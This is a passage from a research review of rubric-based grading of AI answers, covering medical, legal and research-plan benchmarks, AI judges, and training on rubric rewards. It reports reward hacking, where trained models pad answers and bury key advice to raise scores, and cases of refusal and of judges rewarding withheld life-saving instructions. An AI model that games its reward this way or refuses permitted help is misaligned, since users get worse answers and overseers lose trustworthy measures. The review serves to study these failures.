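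The data cannot show how much of the disagreement reflects different values. Two physicians might differ because one cares more about caution, because they read the criterion differently, or because one was careless. Measuring carelessness would have required some physicians to grade the same case twice, and none did. The amount of carelessness could be considerable. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who looked again at borderline biopsies repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Also, 94% of cases had just two graders, so a split could mean that one physician's judgment was unusual or that physicians in general are divided.

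The researchers also added a term for physicians who are consistently strict or lenient on particular criteria, which is the closest this data comes to measuring a stable difference in standards. The term accounted for roughly 8% of the total variance, about half of what had been attributed to the criterion, and left the remainder unchanged.

Missing information had a clearer effect. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases when the conversation was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13.2% when nothing was uncertain and 13.4% when the medical knowledge itself was uncertain. Writing fuller conversations could therefore prevent some disagreement. But these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it remains unexplained.

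### Reversing the criteria

In the reversal experiment by Bagaria and colleagues, described at the start, the judge (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from 2024) changed its verdict on only 16.8% of replies from Google's Gemma and 32.2% of those from Meta's Llama. Mistral-7B wrote the reversed criteria, and the researchers checked them by hand.

| Verdicts on the original and reversed criterion | Gemma's replies | Llama's replies |
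|---|---|---|
| One "met", one "not met" | 168 | 322 |
| Both "met" | 8 | 31 |
| Both "not met" | 824 | 646 |

When the judge accepted either version of a criterion, it rejected the other in more than 90% of cases, so it was not simply repeating its first verdict on a reply. In nearly all the apparent failures, it rejected both versions, which can be correct. For example, if a criterion requires the reply to recommend stopping a drug, a model might reverse it to require a recommendation to continue. A reply that never mentions the drug meets neither. Such a pair would pass a check by hand, because the two criteria have opposite meanings. Only a plain negation, such as "does not recommend stopping the drug", guarantees that a reply meets exactly one version. The low rates therefore exaggerate how often the judge ignored the criterion, though it is unclear by how much.

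Bagaria and colleagues' other experiment, which changed the reply instead of the criterion, is stronger evidence against this judge. It judged 37.7% of pairs correctly and got 17.8% the wrong way round, where a coin toss for each reply would give 25% of each. The judge seems to have been only somewhat better than guessing, although Mistral also wrote these replies and some may not have done what was asked.

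The researchers also trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdict from the text of the criterion alone, without the conversation or reply. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" verdicts, was between 80% and 88% on new criteria, compared with 50% for guessing. On Gemma's and Llama's replies, its plain accuracy (83% and 84%) was lower than that of a rule that always predicts the more common verdict (89% and 88%). Its accuracy also differed by up to nine points between two of the researchers' analyses, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

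Even a good judge can give predictable verdicts. Weak models rarely state an exact dose, so a perfect judge would usually mark a criterion that requires one "not met", and a classifier could learn to predict that verdict from the criterion's wording. The physicians' verdicts were also partly predictable, since the criterion alone explained up to 15.8% of their variance.

A newer judge, Qwen3.8-27B, appears to follow criteria much more closely. One of the conversations that Hisada and colleagues adapted, originally in Brazilian Portuguese, is about acute chest pain. In a direct translation into Japanese, one criterion still gave 9 points for telling the user to call Brazil's emergency numbers, and the judge marked it "not met" for all 54 replies. Once the criterion named Japan's number, 119, the judge marked it "met" for 48 of the same replies. The other six had not given the number. As in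 Bagaria's experiment, the reply stayed fixed while the criterion changed, but here the judge followed the text exactly, even when that meant denying credit to replies that gave Japanese users the right number.

Stronger judges still make mistakes. When Qwen3.8-27B graded the same replies twice by the same criteria, 7.3% of its verdicts changed. *RubricEval* (2026), a test of verdicts on single criteria outside medicine, found that even GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 did poorly on hard cases.

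### When the judge also gives an overall verdict

HealthBench calculates the total by formula, so the judge cannot depart from the rubric when it combines the criteria. Many other tests let the judge do the combining. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, measured how closely such overall verdicts follow the judge's own scores. On 500 difficult questions from users, judges compared pairs of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. The researchers looked for the weights that best predicted the verdict:

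overall verdict = constant + (weight 1 × correctness) + … + (weight 5 × style) + unexplained part

They also tried a more flexible formula with squares and products of the scores. It still left 26% of the variance unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 52% to 61% for QwQ-32B. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, the unexplained share was 71% when the judge reasoned first and 87% to 90% when it did not.

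Some of this may be because judges followed the instruction to decide how much each criterion should count for the task at hand, while the formula uses the same weights for every question. Suppose a judge bases its verdict entirely on correctness for half the questions and entirely on style for the other half. If the two scores are unrelated, fixed weights would explain only 50% of its verdicts, even though it followed the instruction.

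This defense works only if the criterion scores differ from one another. Feuer and colleagues report that correlations between criteria were often above 0.93. If that holds for individual answers, the same calculation leaves less than 4% unexplained, because it hardly matters which criterion gets the weight. Failed outputs account for some of DeepSeek's result, since 13% to 17% of its scores without reasoning were unreadable and the researchers recorded them as ties. But those ties are far too few to explain a figure near 90%, so this judge probably based many verdicts on something other than its stated scores.

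People's overall judgments also depart from their criterion scores, as the InfoBench experts' did in the study by Huynh and colleagues. A person may depart from the scores because the rubric omits something valuable. The AI judges were explicitly told to use no other criteria, so they fail to follow the rubric when they depart from their scores, even if the verdict is good.

### Agreement without shared values or shared instructions

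The four explanations at the start of this report all assume that the judge responds to the answer. HealthBench suggests that the judge and physicians may also agree partly because some criteria are easier to meet than others. A judge could ignore the answer and report only how often answers usually meet each criterion. Its scores would still correlate with a physician's verdicts, at the square root of the criterion's share of the variance. That correlation is 0.40 with the 15.8% share in the table, or about 0.28 if half of that share comes from physicians' individual standards. The verdicts of two physicians who both read the answer correlate at only about 0.36.

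The comparison is somewhat unfair to the physicians, because a usual rate varies less than a single yes-or-no verdict. A judge that had the average physician's opinion of every reply would reach about 0.6. Still, the judge in this example predicts a physician's verdict about as well as another physician does, without sharing any of the physicians' values or following any of their instructions.

Current judges are unlikely to work this way, because Qwen3.8-27B closely followed the change in emergency numbers. But an ordinary kappa would not rule it out, because it corrects for how often graders say "met" overall, not on each criterion. Calculating kappa separately for each criterion would remove this source of agreement. Researchers could also give the judge replies from other conversations. If its verdicts barely change, they barely depend on the replies, even if they agree well with physicians'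 verdicts.

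## Legal work: criteria against overall judgment by the same lawyers

The HealthBench physicians marked separate criteria but did not choose between whole replies. In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected both kinds of judgment from one pool of 51 practising lawyers. The lawyers gave 1,539 rubric scores and made 1,530 choices between two answers on 30 legal tasks.

The tasks came from Harvey, a legal AI company, and included drafting counterarguments to a brief and rewriting a contract clause in the client's favor. Legal experts had written a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria for each task. The rubrics awarded points for substance, structure and style, and deducted points for faults such as invented facts.

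### Three levels of answer

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the answers. Its prompt named six qualities (analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position and handling of ambiguity) and set all six to "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". It wrote 50 versions for each task at each level. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience found the differences realistic. When GPT-5.4 compared answers from neighboring levels, it preferred the higher one about two-thirds of the time. Some other ways of varying the answers gave clearer results, but the researchers did not want the choices to be too easy.

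The lawyers alternated between two methods. On one task, a lawyer used the rubric to score an answer from each level. On the next, the lawyer compared three answers in pairs without a rubric and had to pick a winner each time. Because no lawyer used both methods on the same task, their pairwise choices are close to unaided preference, though they had seen rubrics for other tasks.

To see how well each method recovered the intended order, Yang and colleagues first pooled the judgments on each task. They averaged the rubric scores at each level. For the choices, they used a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each level a strength θ that best explains how often it won:

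probability that level A beats level B = exp(θ_A) / (exp(θ_A) + exp(θ_B))

They then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the resulting order and the intended one. With three levels and no ties, the correlation is 1 for the right order, 0.5 if two neighboring levels are swapped, and −1 for the reverse order. Random orders average 0. The second metric, the win rate, is calculated without pooling. It is the share of individual choices or pairs of rubric scores that favored the higher level, with a tie counting as half.

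| | Choices between answers | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Win rate of the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Pairs of levels in the right order after pooling | 91% | 57% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The gap in correlation looks far larger than the gap in win rate because pooling magnifies a small advantage. Each comparison of two levels on a task had about 17 choices. If 17 lawyers each have a 66.9% chance of choosing the higher level, the majority will choose it about 93% of the time. If each has a 54.2% chance, the majority will do so about 64% of the time. A single lawyer's choice was only modestly better at identifying the higher level than a single lawyer's rubric scores.

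### Is the intended order the right standard?

The intended order came from a prompt to a language model, so recovering it is not the same as recovering what lawyers value. Lawyers with at least 20 years in practice matched it least, choosing the higher level 55.7% of the time, compared with about 74% for those with seven years or less. The senior group had only seven lawyers, but if the order captured legal quality well, they should have been at least as good at recognizing it as the less experienced lawyers.

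The lawyers also agreed little with one another. When two of them compared the same levels on the same task, they favored the same level 55.3% of the time. If each had independently favored the higher level 66.9% of the time, they would have agreed 55.7% of the time (0.669² + 0.331²). Their choices therefore show no sign of a common view beyond a mild general tendency to favor the higher level, although they usually read different versions of the answers.

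The rubric still looks weak when its scores are compared with the same lawyers' pooled choices instead of the intended order. The choices put 82 of the 90 pairs of levels in the intended order, and the rubric scores put 51 in that order. The two methods therefore agreed on between 43 (48%) and 59 (66%) of the pairs, depending on how much those two sets overlap.

But the lawyers' preferences were partly for length. The higher-level answer was longer in 99.3% of comparisons, so always choosing the longer answer would have matched the intended order almost perfectly. To test the effect of length, 12 of the lawyers returned for 300 more comparisons. Each lawyer again saw an "excellent" answer from an earlier comparison, this time beside a new lower-level answer that was longer. The share of choices favoring the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

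Yang and colleagues estimate the effect by assuming that extra length helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it:

effect of length = (70.3 − 43.7) / 2 = 13.3 points

remaining advantage = (70.3 + 43.7) / 2 − 50 = 7.0 points

Length would then account for about two-thirds of the original 20.3-point advantage over an even split. This estimate is rough, since the 95% interval for the share not explained by length runs from 6% to 57%. As with the Reddit summaries, length may also have been a fair reason to prefer an answer, and rewriting an answer to lengthen it may have improved it.

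If the same two-thirds applied to the main experiment, lawyers would have chosen the higher level about 56% of the time at equal length, just above the 54.2% for rubric scores. The researchers did not have lawyers score the longer answers with the rubric, so it is unclear whether lawyers' choices would still favor the higher level more often than their rubric scores if length were equal.

### Why the rubric scores separated the levels so poorly

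The data allow a partial test of several explanations:

- Ties were common. In about 75% of comparisons on a single criterion, answers from two levels earned the same points. But even where the points differed, the higher level won only 53% to 57% of the time, so ties can't be the whole problem.
- Deductions mattered little for the lawyers. Without them, the share of tasks with the right order rose from 60% to 63% for good against intermediate and from 57% to 63% for excellent against intermediate, and stayed at 53% for excellent against good.
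- Marking error was substantial. In the few cases where several lawyers scored the same answer, their agreement was moderate (0.442). Averaging about 17 scores per level should have removed much of this error, but a small real difference could still have been lost.
- Missing criteria are plausible. In five rubrics that the researchers examined, 67 of the 84 criteria related to the six qualities in the prompt, but mostly to completeness. Good judgment and nuance probably earned little.
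- The weights are untested, because the researchers did not try other point values for the positive criteria.

The emphasis on completeness makes the low scores more surprising. Excellent answers were typically twice as long as intermediate ones, yet GPT-5.4, using the same rubrics, gave them only about 10% more positive points (10.3 against 9.4). Most of the extra text apparently added little that the rubrics rewarded. It may have contained insights the rubric writers did not anticipate, or just padding.

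The experiment also changed two things at once. Lawyers with the rubric scored answers one at a time on separate criteria, while lawyers without it compared two whole answers. Comparing may be easier than scoring, as it was for GPT-5 in Landesberg's study. Two more groups, one giving single answers an overall score and one comparing answers criterion by criterion, would show how much of the difference came from the criteria.

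### AI judges on the same answers

Eight AI judges repeated both kinds of grading, and all eight recovered the intended order better when they chose between answers than when they used the rubric. The table gives the win rate of the higher level for five of them.

| Judge | Choices between answers | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
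| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |

Claude Opus 4.8 matched the intended order far more often than the lawyers did, but that doesn't show it is a better judge of legal work. A Claude model wrote the answers from a description of excellence, and Opus 4.8 may have judged them by the same idea of excellence, or by their extra length.

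GPT-5.4 applied the same rubric to the same answers as the lawyers, but its scores failed for a different reason. It gave higher-level answers more positive points but also deducted more from them, perhaps because longer answers contain more to criticize. Without deductions, the share of tasks on which it ranked excellent answers above intermediate ones rose from 37% to 83%.

Sharing the rubric did not bring GPT-5.4 and the lawyers closer together either. Their rankings correlated at 0.200 when both used the rubric and 0.375 when both chose without it. For GPT-5.4-mini, the correlations were 0.242 and 0.611. The correlations under the rubric were low partly because the scores differed little between levels, so small errors could change the order. The higher correlations without the rubric could come from the models and lawyers responding similarly to surface features, such as word count and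 the number of headings. These features predicted GPT-5.4-mini's choices better than GPT-5.4's, and GPT-5.4-mini also agreed more with the lawyers.

Real answers are often strong in some ways and weak in others, so the researchers also generated answers with the six qualities at different levels. GPT-5.4 chose the answer with the higher average level 58% of the time without the rubric and 45% of the time with it. No lawyers graded these answers.

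### How a sum can reward the worse answer

A sum of criteria can miss overall quality even when every criterion is marked correctly. In an invented example, a client has lost a case and asks how to appeal. The rubric has seven criteria worth 15 points: 3 for the correct filing deadline, 2 for the right court, 2 for each of three grounds of appeal, 2 for a summary of the judgment and 2 for an estimate of costs.

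Answer A meets every criterion except the first, because it gives the deadline as 60 days instead of 30. It scores 12 out of 15, or 80%. Answer B gives the correct deadline, the correct court and two grounds of appeal, but nothing else, and scores 9, or 60%. A client who relied on answer A could file too late and lose the right to appeal, so a sensible lawyer would choose B.

Giving the deadline more than 6 points would put B ahead. But sending the appeal to the wrong court might be just as damaging. One error can outweigh everything else in an answer only if its criterion carries more than half of all the points, and two criteria can't both do that. So a sum with fixed weights can't make two different errors fatal. Capping the score of any answer with a fatal error would solve this, but only for errors the rubric's author had foreseen.

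### Can criteria replace an overall judgment?

In *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, Sadler (2009) makes the general case against relying on such sums. The article compares two ways of grading university work that has no single correct answer, such as essays and design projects. Analytic grading combines criterion scores by formula. In holistic grading, the teacher judges the whole work first and uses criteria only to explain the grade.

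Sadler argues that grading by criteria and grading by overall judgment would give many works different grades even if teachers made no mistakes, because a fixed list of criteria often leaves out a work's special characteristics. Two essays can be equally good in quite different ways, and a list written beforehand can't cover them all. The argument does not apply to technical tasks whose criteria cover every aspect of quality, such as whether a solution works, how efficient it is and how well it handles difficult cases.

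The argument assumes that each work has a "true" grade, which both methods are meant to approximate. Sadler acknowledges that this leaves open what a true grade could be. *JudgmentBench* has the same problem, and its intended order is only a substitute for a true grade.

The main objection to overall judgment is that it can hide bias and leaves nothing to audit. Universities moved toward explicit criteria from the mid-1990s partly to make grading less arbitrary and to show students the grounds for their grades. Bloxham, in *Investigating assessment judgement in higher education*, lists well-documented unreliability, mental shortcuts and biases among the main issues in research on university marking. The lawyers' choices illustrate the problem, because finding out how much length might have influenced them required an extra experiment. Yang and colleagues accept that rubrics remain useful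 when people need to know why one answer beat another.

The objection is strong, but criteria make grading transparent only if graders judge them one by one. Yang and colleagues, like Becker, cite evidence that a single impression can affect several scores. The rubric then makes an overall judgment look like several separate findings. Bloxham also lists markers' failure to use written standards at all.

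The need for an audit is also a reason to record criterion scores, but not necessarily to add them up. A lawyer could choose the better answer first and then mark the criteria that explain the choice. Recording both would reveal any conflict between them, which a choice or a total alone would not, and someone could then check whether the rubric had missed something or the lawyer had been swayed by length.

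### Testing criteria against people's choices

Developers can also use overall judgments to check a rubric before relying on it. The selection method in *PReMISE*, mentioned earlier, does this in four steps:

1. A language model reads 1,000 pairs of answers that people have already compared, and lists 5 to 15 criteria on which the two answers in each pair differ.
2. It merges similar criteria, and the method keeps those that came up often.
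3. An AI judge scores the preferred and rejected answers on each remaining criterion.
4. A criterion stays only if the preferred answer scores higher in a large enough share of the pairs to which it applies.

The last step removes criteria that distinguish answers but don't predict which one people prefer. For example, the answers in many pairs may differ in brevity, even though people prefer the shorter one only half the time.

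The selection improved the judges' predictions of people's choices, but agreement among the judges fell slightly, from an alpha of 0.531 to 0.499. The benefit also depends on the judge. Qwen3-32B, the smallest of the three judges tested, predicted people's choices worse with the selected criteria than with no rubric.

The method inherits any bias in the choices it learns from. Yang's lawyers preferred the longer answer about two-thirds of the time, so a criterion that rewarded length would pass any threshold below that. Testing criteria one at a time also does not protect against rare but fatal errors. If only a few pairs in a thousand contain a wrong deadline, a criterion about deadlines may apply too rarely to be considered.

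*PReMISE* includes a separate repair for criteria that are easy to exploit. One model writes answers designed to score well on a criterion while violating its purpose, and another checks whether they do. A third model then proposes changes to the criterion, such as a cap on the score or a rule that strengths elsewhere can't make up for a particular failure. The appeal rubric needed rules of this kind. In a version that allowed no loss of agreement during development, successful attacks fell from 46.4% to 36.0%. The judges predicted people's choices no better than before (65.0% before and 64.9% after), so a rubric can become harder to exploit without fitting preferences better.

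### Nine ways a rubric can fail

Another way to check a rubric is to look for faults in its text. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, built a taxonomy of such faults from 85 rubrics, some written by people and some by language models. Three experts reviewed each rubric, producing 255 annotations. In the first round they wrote free-form criticisms, which GPT-5.2 grouped into possible categories. The experts revised the categories over three more rounds, until they found no new kinds of fault in new rubrics.

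| Affects | Fault | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Subjective language | "Clear and sufficiently detailed", with no explanation |
| Reliability | Ungrounded verification | "Totals are correct", with no answer key |
| Reliability | Several requirements in one criterion | One score for accuracy, concision and engaging style |
| Content validity | Missing criteria | The task asks for a subject line, but no criterion covers it |
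| Content validity | Rigid requirements | One programming tool is compulsory when others would do |
| Content validity | Redundant criteria | Separate points for "clear writing" and "clarity of prose" |
| Content validity | Hackability | Points for ten advantages, relevant or not |
| Content validity | Misalignment | Academic citations required in a haiku |
| Content validity | Miscalibrated weighting | 5 points for a filename, 1 for the main recommendation |

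The first three faults tend to lower agreement. The other six don't necessarily lower it, and neither do the omissions from essay rubrics. Two graders can agree perfectly that a haiku lacks citations, for example, even though a haiku doesn't need them.

To measure the effect of weighting, Aich and colleagues calculate the largest share of the points an answer can keep after failing one essential criterion and meeting all the others. In the appeal rubric, if the deadline and the court are both essential, an answer that names the wrong court keeps 13 of 15 points, or 87%. Across 60 rubrics written by experts for tests of professional and computer tasks, the average share was 95%. A high share is hard to avoid in long rubrics, since 20 equally weighted criteria also give 95%.

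Of the 48 assessable rubrics, 10 gave more points to less essential criteria. The "expert panel" that decided what was essential consisted of five personas played by GPT-5.5, so the result shows that the rubric writers and an AI model had different priorities, not that the writers were wrong. With only five votes per criterion, some of the reversals may also be due to chance.

The researchers then damaged the 60 rubrics to see whether they could diagnose the fault. In 75.0% of cases, a simple classifier using 17 measurements of each rubric correctly identified which of eight faults they had introduced. Claude Opus 4.8 saw only the task and the rubric, and had to name the fault or say there was none. It was right 56.7% of the time and recognized only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound.

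The classifier's measurements compared each damaged rubric with the original, which a developer would not have. This matters most for missing criteria, where the clearest sign was that the damaged rubric had become shorter. A developer whose rubric lacked an important criterion from the start could still get a clue from people's overall choices, if people consistently preferred one of two answers that the rubric scored equally.

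## Training on rubric scores: higher marks and better answers compared

If a rubric gives too many points for a minor criterion, a developer who uses it only to compare answers will get some comparisons wrong. This fault does more damage when the score is used as a reward, because training then changes the model until its answers get those points.

### How a score becomes a reward

According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), the most common rubric reward adds up the weights of the criteria an answer meets and divides the total by the maximum possible score, as HealthBench does. Negative totals count as zero.

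In both training experiments described below, the model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and training made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. A criterion that all eight answers meet, or that none of them meets, has no effect because it doesn't change the differences between their scores. The model therefore learns only from criteria that some of the answers meet. Each criterion is worth a fixed number of points however difficult it is, so meeting the easy ones is the quickest way to a higher score. In a medical answer, a reminder to drink water may add as many points as the right decision about how urgently the patient needs care.

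Agreement between the judge and people can fall during this process even if neither changes. Suppose an answer's score is the sum of two unrelated parts, one for qualities that people value and one for extras they don't care about. Among the untrained model's answers, the first part has a standard deviation of 2 points and the second of 1 point. The score then correlates with what people value at:

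2 / √(2² + 1²) = 0.89

Training teaches the model to supply most of the valued qualities every time, so the first part's standard deviation shrinks to 0.5. The correlation is now:

0.5 / √(0.5² + 1²) = 0.45

The earlier agreement figure is out of date, and further training will mostly add extras. If people dislike the extras, perhaps because they make answers longer, the answers will get worse as the scores rise.

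### Research plans that experts preferred

Rubric rewards can still lead to answers that people prefer, as Goel, Hazra and colleagues found in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025). They trained Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open model, to write research plans. Another language model had extracted research goals from published machine-learning papers, along with a rubric of ten items for each goal. Training worked as follows:

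1. The model wrote a plan of up to 750 words without seeing the rubric.
2. A frozen copy of the untrained model acted as the judge. For each rubric item, it checked the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, which required, for example, specific detail, no overlooked flaws and no needless cost.
3. An item counted as satisfied only if that part of the plan broke none of the guidelines.
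4. The reward was the share of items satisfied, minus 1 if the plan was too long.

The researchers added the length limit because plans had grown much longer in early experiments.

Twenty-five experts then compared the trained and untrained models' plans for 100 goals, with three experts on each goal. All three chose the trained model's plan for 31 goals and the untrained model's for 2.

| Question | Share of judgments favoring the trained model |
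|---|---|
| Which plan would be more useful overall? | 70.0% |
| Which better addresses the goal's requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better research outcomes? | 73.4% |
| Which is sounder? | 72.5% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible? | 36.4% |

The plans became less feasible even though one of the seven guidelines was about cost and effort. The training judge's scores on this guideline rose during training, while those from Claude 4 Sonnet, which the researchers used as a separate check, fell. The training judge applied the guideline badly, and rewarding the plans based on its scores made them worse in this respect.

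After about 120 training steps, the training judge's overall marks kept rising but Claude's did not keep up, and the later plans contained superfluous details. The researchers therefore used the version from step 100. The experts' 70% applies to that version, and they saw no plans from later ones.

### How far the judges agreed with the experts

GPT-5 Thinking, the best of three AI judges, chose the same plan as the expert majority in 75.3% of cases, with a kappa of 0.44. A judge that always picked the trained model's plan would have matched the experts roughly 70% of the time, with a kappa of zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched them in 73.9% of cases, with a kappa of 0.27, and Claude 4 Sonnet did so in 50.0%, with a kappa of 0.08. With so few goals, each percentage could be off by about ten points.

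Goel and colleagues report that agreement was higher on objective criteria than on subjective ones. The judges matched the experts 78% to 84% of the time on which plan better addressed the requirements, but only 50% to 66% of the time on which was clearer to carry out. Correcting for chance removes most of this difference. GPT-5's kappa was 0.33 on both questions, and Claude's was higher for clarity (0.22) than for requirements (−0.09). Only Gemini's kappas fit the reported pattern (0.26 for requirements and 0.09 for clarity). The experts usually favored the trained model's plans on requirements, so a judge that also tended to favor them would often match the experts even if it couldn't tell which individual plans were better. The same tendency would produce less agreement on clarity, where the experts were more evenly divided.

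The experts also marked each rubric item as satisfied or not, using the same seven guidelines as the judges. Despite these shared instructions, GPT-5 matched the expert majority on only about 39% of items, with a kappa of 0.10. Nearly all the disagreement was over items that the experts accepted and the judges rejected. The three judges agreed with the experts 89% to 98% of the time when the experts marked an item as unsatisfied, but only 22% to 49% of the time when they marked it as satisfied. The instructions told the experts to be strict, yet they tended to accept items that a plan addressed imperfectly. This disagreement matters less for training than it would for an exam, because the reward depends on how the plans rank, and a strict grader and a lenient one can still rank them alike.

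Outside machine learning, Goel and colleagues had no experts, and the AI judges gave conflicting results. Claude marked 38.8% of rubric items as satisfied before the model was trained on medical research goals and 43.5% afterwards. But when Claude compared whole plans, it chose the trained model's only 28.5% of the time. GPT-5 and Gemini preferred the trained model's plans in 61% and 69% of comparisons.

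### Medical answers that scored higher and got worse

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a much larger gap of this kind. Its researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical questions with about 30 criteria each, using the weighted sum as the reward. They then measured its answers in two ways on HealthBench, the medical test described earlier:

- Coverage is the score on the criteria written for each individual conversation, which is the figure that published work usually reports.
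- Appropriateness is the score on HealthBench's 34 recurring criteria, which physicians had agreed on and which played no part in training. One asks, for instance, whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 out of 100, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In a repeat of the training, most of the fall came in the first 50 of 300 steps. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both recurring criteria that applied, one of which required that the answer not bury the referral in text.

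Before training the model, the researchers edited its answers to 300 medical questions and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, less than the 1.1-point change from merely rewording an answer. A model could therefore leave out the most important advice and still increase its reward by naming one more item.

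No people judged the trained model's answers. Both scores came from an AI judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had earlier agreed with physicians on the recurring criteria nearly as well as physicians agreed with each other (macro F1 of 0.62 against 0.65). It did worse on criteria about complex responses (0.45 against 0.57), so it may be less reliable on very long answers. Appropriateness also fell under other AI judges, but by different amounts. It dropped from 33.7 to 14.4 when GPT-5.6 Luna was the judge, and from 78.0 to 69.8 with Doubao-lite, a model from the same family as the training judge.

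The same two judges, using the same criteria, agreed less about the answers written after training. Doubao-lite passed an answer that DeepSeek failed on 27.5% of the physicians' criteria before training and on 44% to 46% afterward.

The researchers also had AI judges compare whole answers without a rubric. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and the table leaves out ties and inconsistent choices.

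| Subject (300 pairs each) | DeepSeek: untrained – trained | GPT-5.6 Luna: untrained – trained |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 136 – 71 | 229 – 16 |
| Science | 3 – 262 | 151 – 15 |
| Dialogue | 45 – 138 | 81 – 99 |
| Writing | 0 – 292 | 4 – 266 |

Both judges rated the trained model's medical answers worse and its writing better, so training on a weighted sum does not always make answers worse. They reached opposite conclusions about science, where the trained model's answers were more complete but less focused. The judges seem to have weighed those qualities differently, and only human evaluators could settle which weighting is closer to what readers want.

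### Changing how the criteria combine

The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a failure clause, which cancels the group's points if the answer makes a specified error, such as delaying urgent care. If the appeal rubric from the previous section put the deadline and the court in one group, an answer that got either wrong would lose all of that group's points.

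| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Same criteria, grouped without rewriting | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |

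ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness that the weighted sum had lost, or 38%. For the larger Qwen3-8B, it recovered about half of the loss. That model scored 62.5 before training, 29.5 with the weighted sum and 45.8 with ProRubric. Both models were therefore still less appropriate by this measure than they had been before training. Points from different groups still add up, so a model could still gain points by adding material.

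A simpler change worked just as well for appropriateness. The judge read the whole checklist and gave the answer a single mark from 1 to 10, which brought the appropriateness score to 36.7. This fits the evidence from legal work that adding up criteria can miss what an overall judgment catches. Neither shorter answers nor tripling the weights of the most critical criteria solved the problem, and the tripled weights left appropriateness at 25.3.

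Neither this experiment nor the one on research plans used the usual penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. When the medical researchers added a strong penalty to the weighted sum, appropriateness recovered to 49.3, but coverage reached only 28.4. The penalty mostly prevented the damage by keeping the model from learning much.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* concludes that the way criteria combine is the main cause. Mahmoud and colleagues, whose earlier work it cites, attributed the problem to criteria missing from the rubric, and one of the new results supports that explanation too. The researchers added one criterion to every rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. With the weighted sum, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as it had with grouping. With ProRubric it rose to 43.1. The researchers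 leave these gains out of their main results because the new criterion covers nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria. Their caution is justified, since the test was no longer independent of the reward.

### Long specifications used as rubrics

Some companies publish long documents that describe how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, and an AI judge can use such a document as a rubric. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested how consistently judges apply the Model Spec. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, they gave its full text to Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which classed 5,000 answers from OpenAI models as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous.

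Pairs of judges agreed on 67.5% to 76.8% of answers, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.42. Claude found a possible problem in 48.1% of answers, compared with about 36% for each of the other two. The researchers wrote the questions to force a choice between two values, such as following the user's request and giving sound business advice, so judges would probably agree more on ordinary requests. But a detailed specification is most needed in hard cases, and in these cases judges given the same text often interpreted it differently.

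In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model provided it. o3 judged the answer compliant because it contained no false statements. Claude judged it non-compliant because leaving out well-established theories sacrificed factual accuracy. In another, a user wanted a great-grandmother's account of the Holocaust rewritten in slang and emojis, and the model declined. Gemini approved the refusal, citing a passage that lets the assistant push back against requests that harm the user's interests. Claude objected, citing a passage that allows the assistant to transform users' own material. Both judges could cite the text, but it did not specify which passage should take priority.

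If such verdicts became rewards, the choice of judges would matter a lot. On the questions that divided OpenAI's models most, a majority of judges found problems with all five models' answers 9.7% of the time. When one judge's objection was enough to count an answer as a problem, the figure was 49.4%. Compliance is also a poor measure of quality. When a user asked how to build a weapon for self-defense, all the models refused, but only some suggested safer ways to stay protected. The judges passed every answer, so a reward for compliance would not have favored the more helpful ones.

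Judges can also agree on a reading that defeats a rule's purpose. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested a Model Spec statement under which the assistant should try to prevent imminent harm, but also admit its lack of expertise and give only generic advice. In one emergency, AI judges marked answers non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR. That is a defensible reading of the words, and a person told to apply them strictly might agree. But a model rewarded according to these verdicts would learn to withhold instructions that could save a life.

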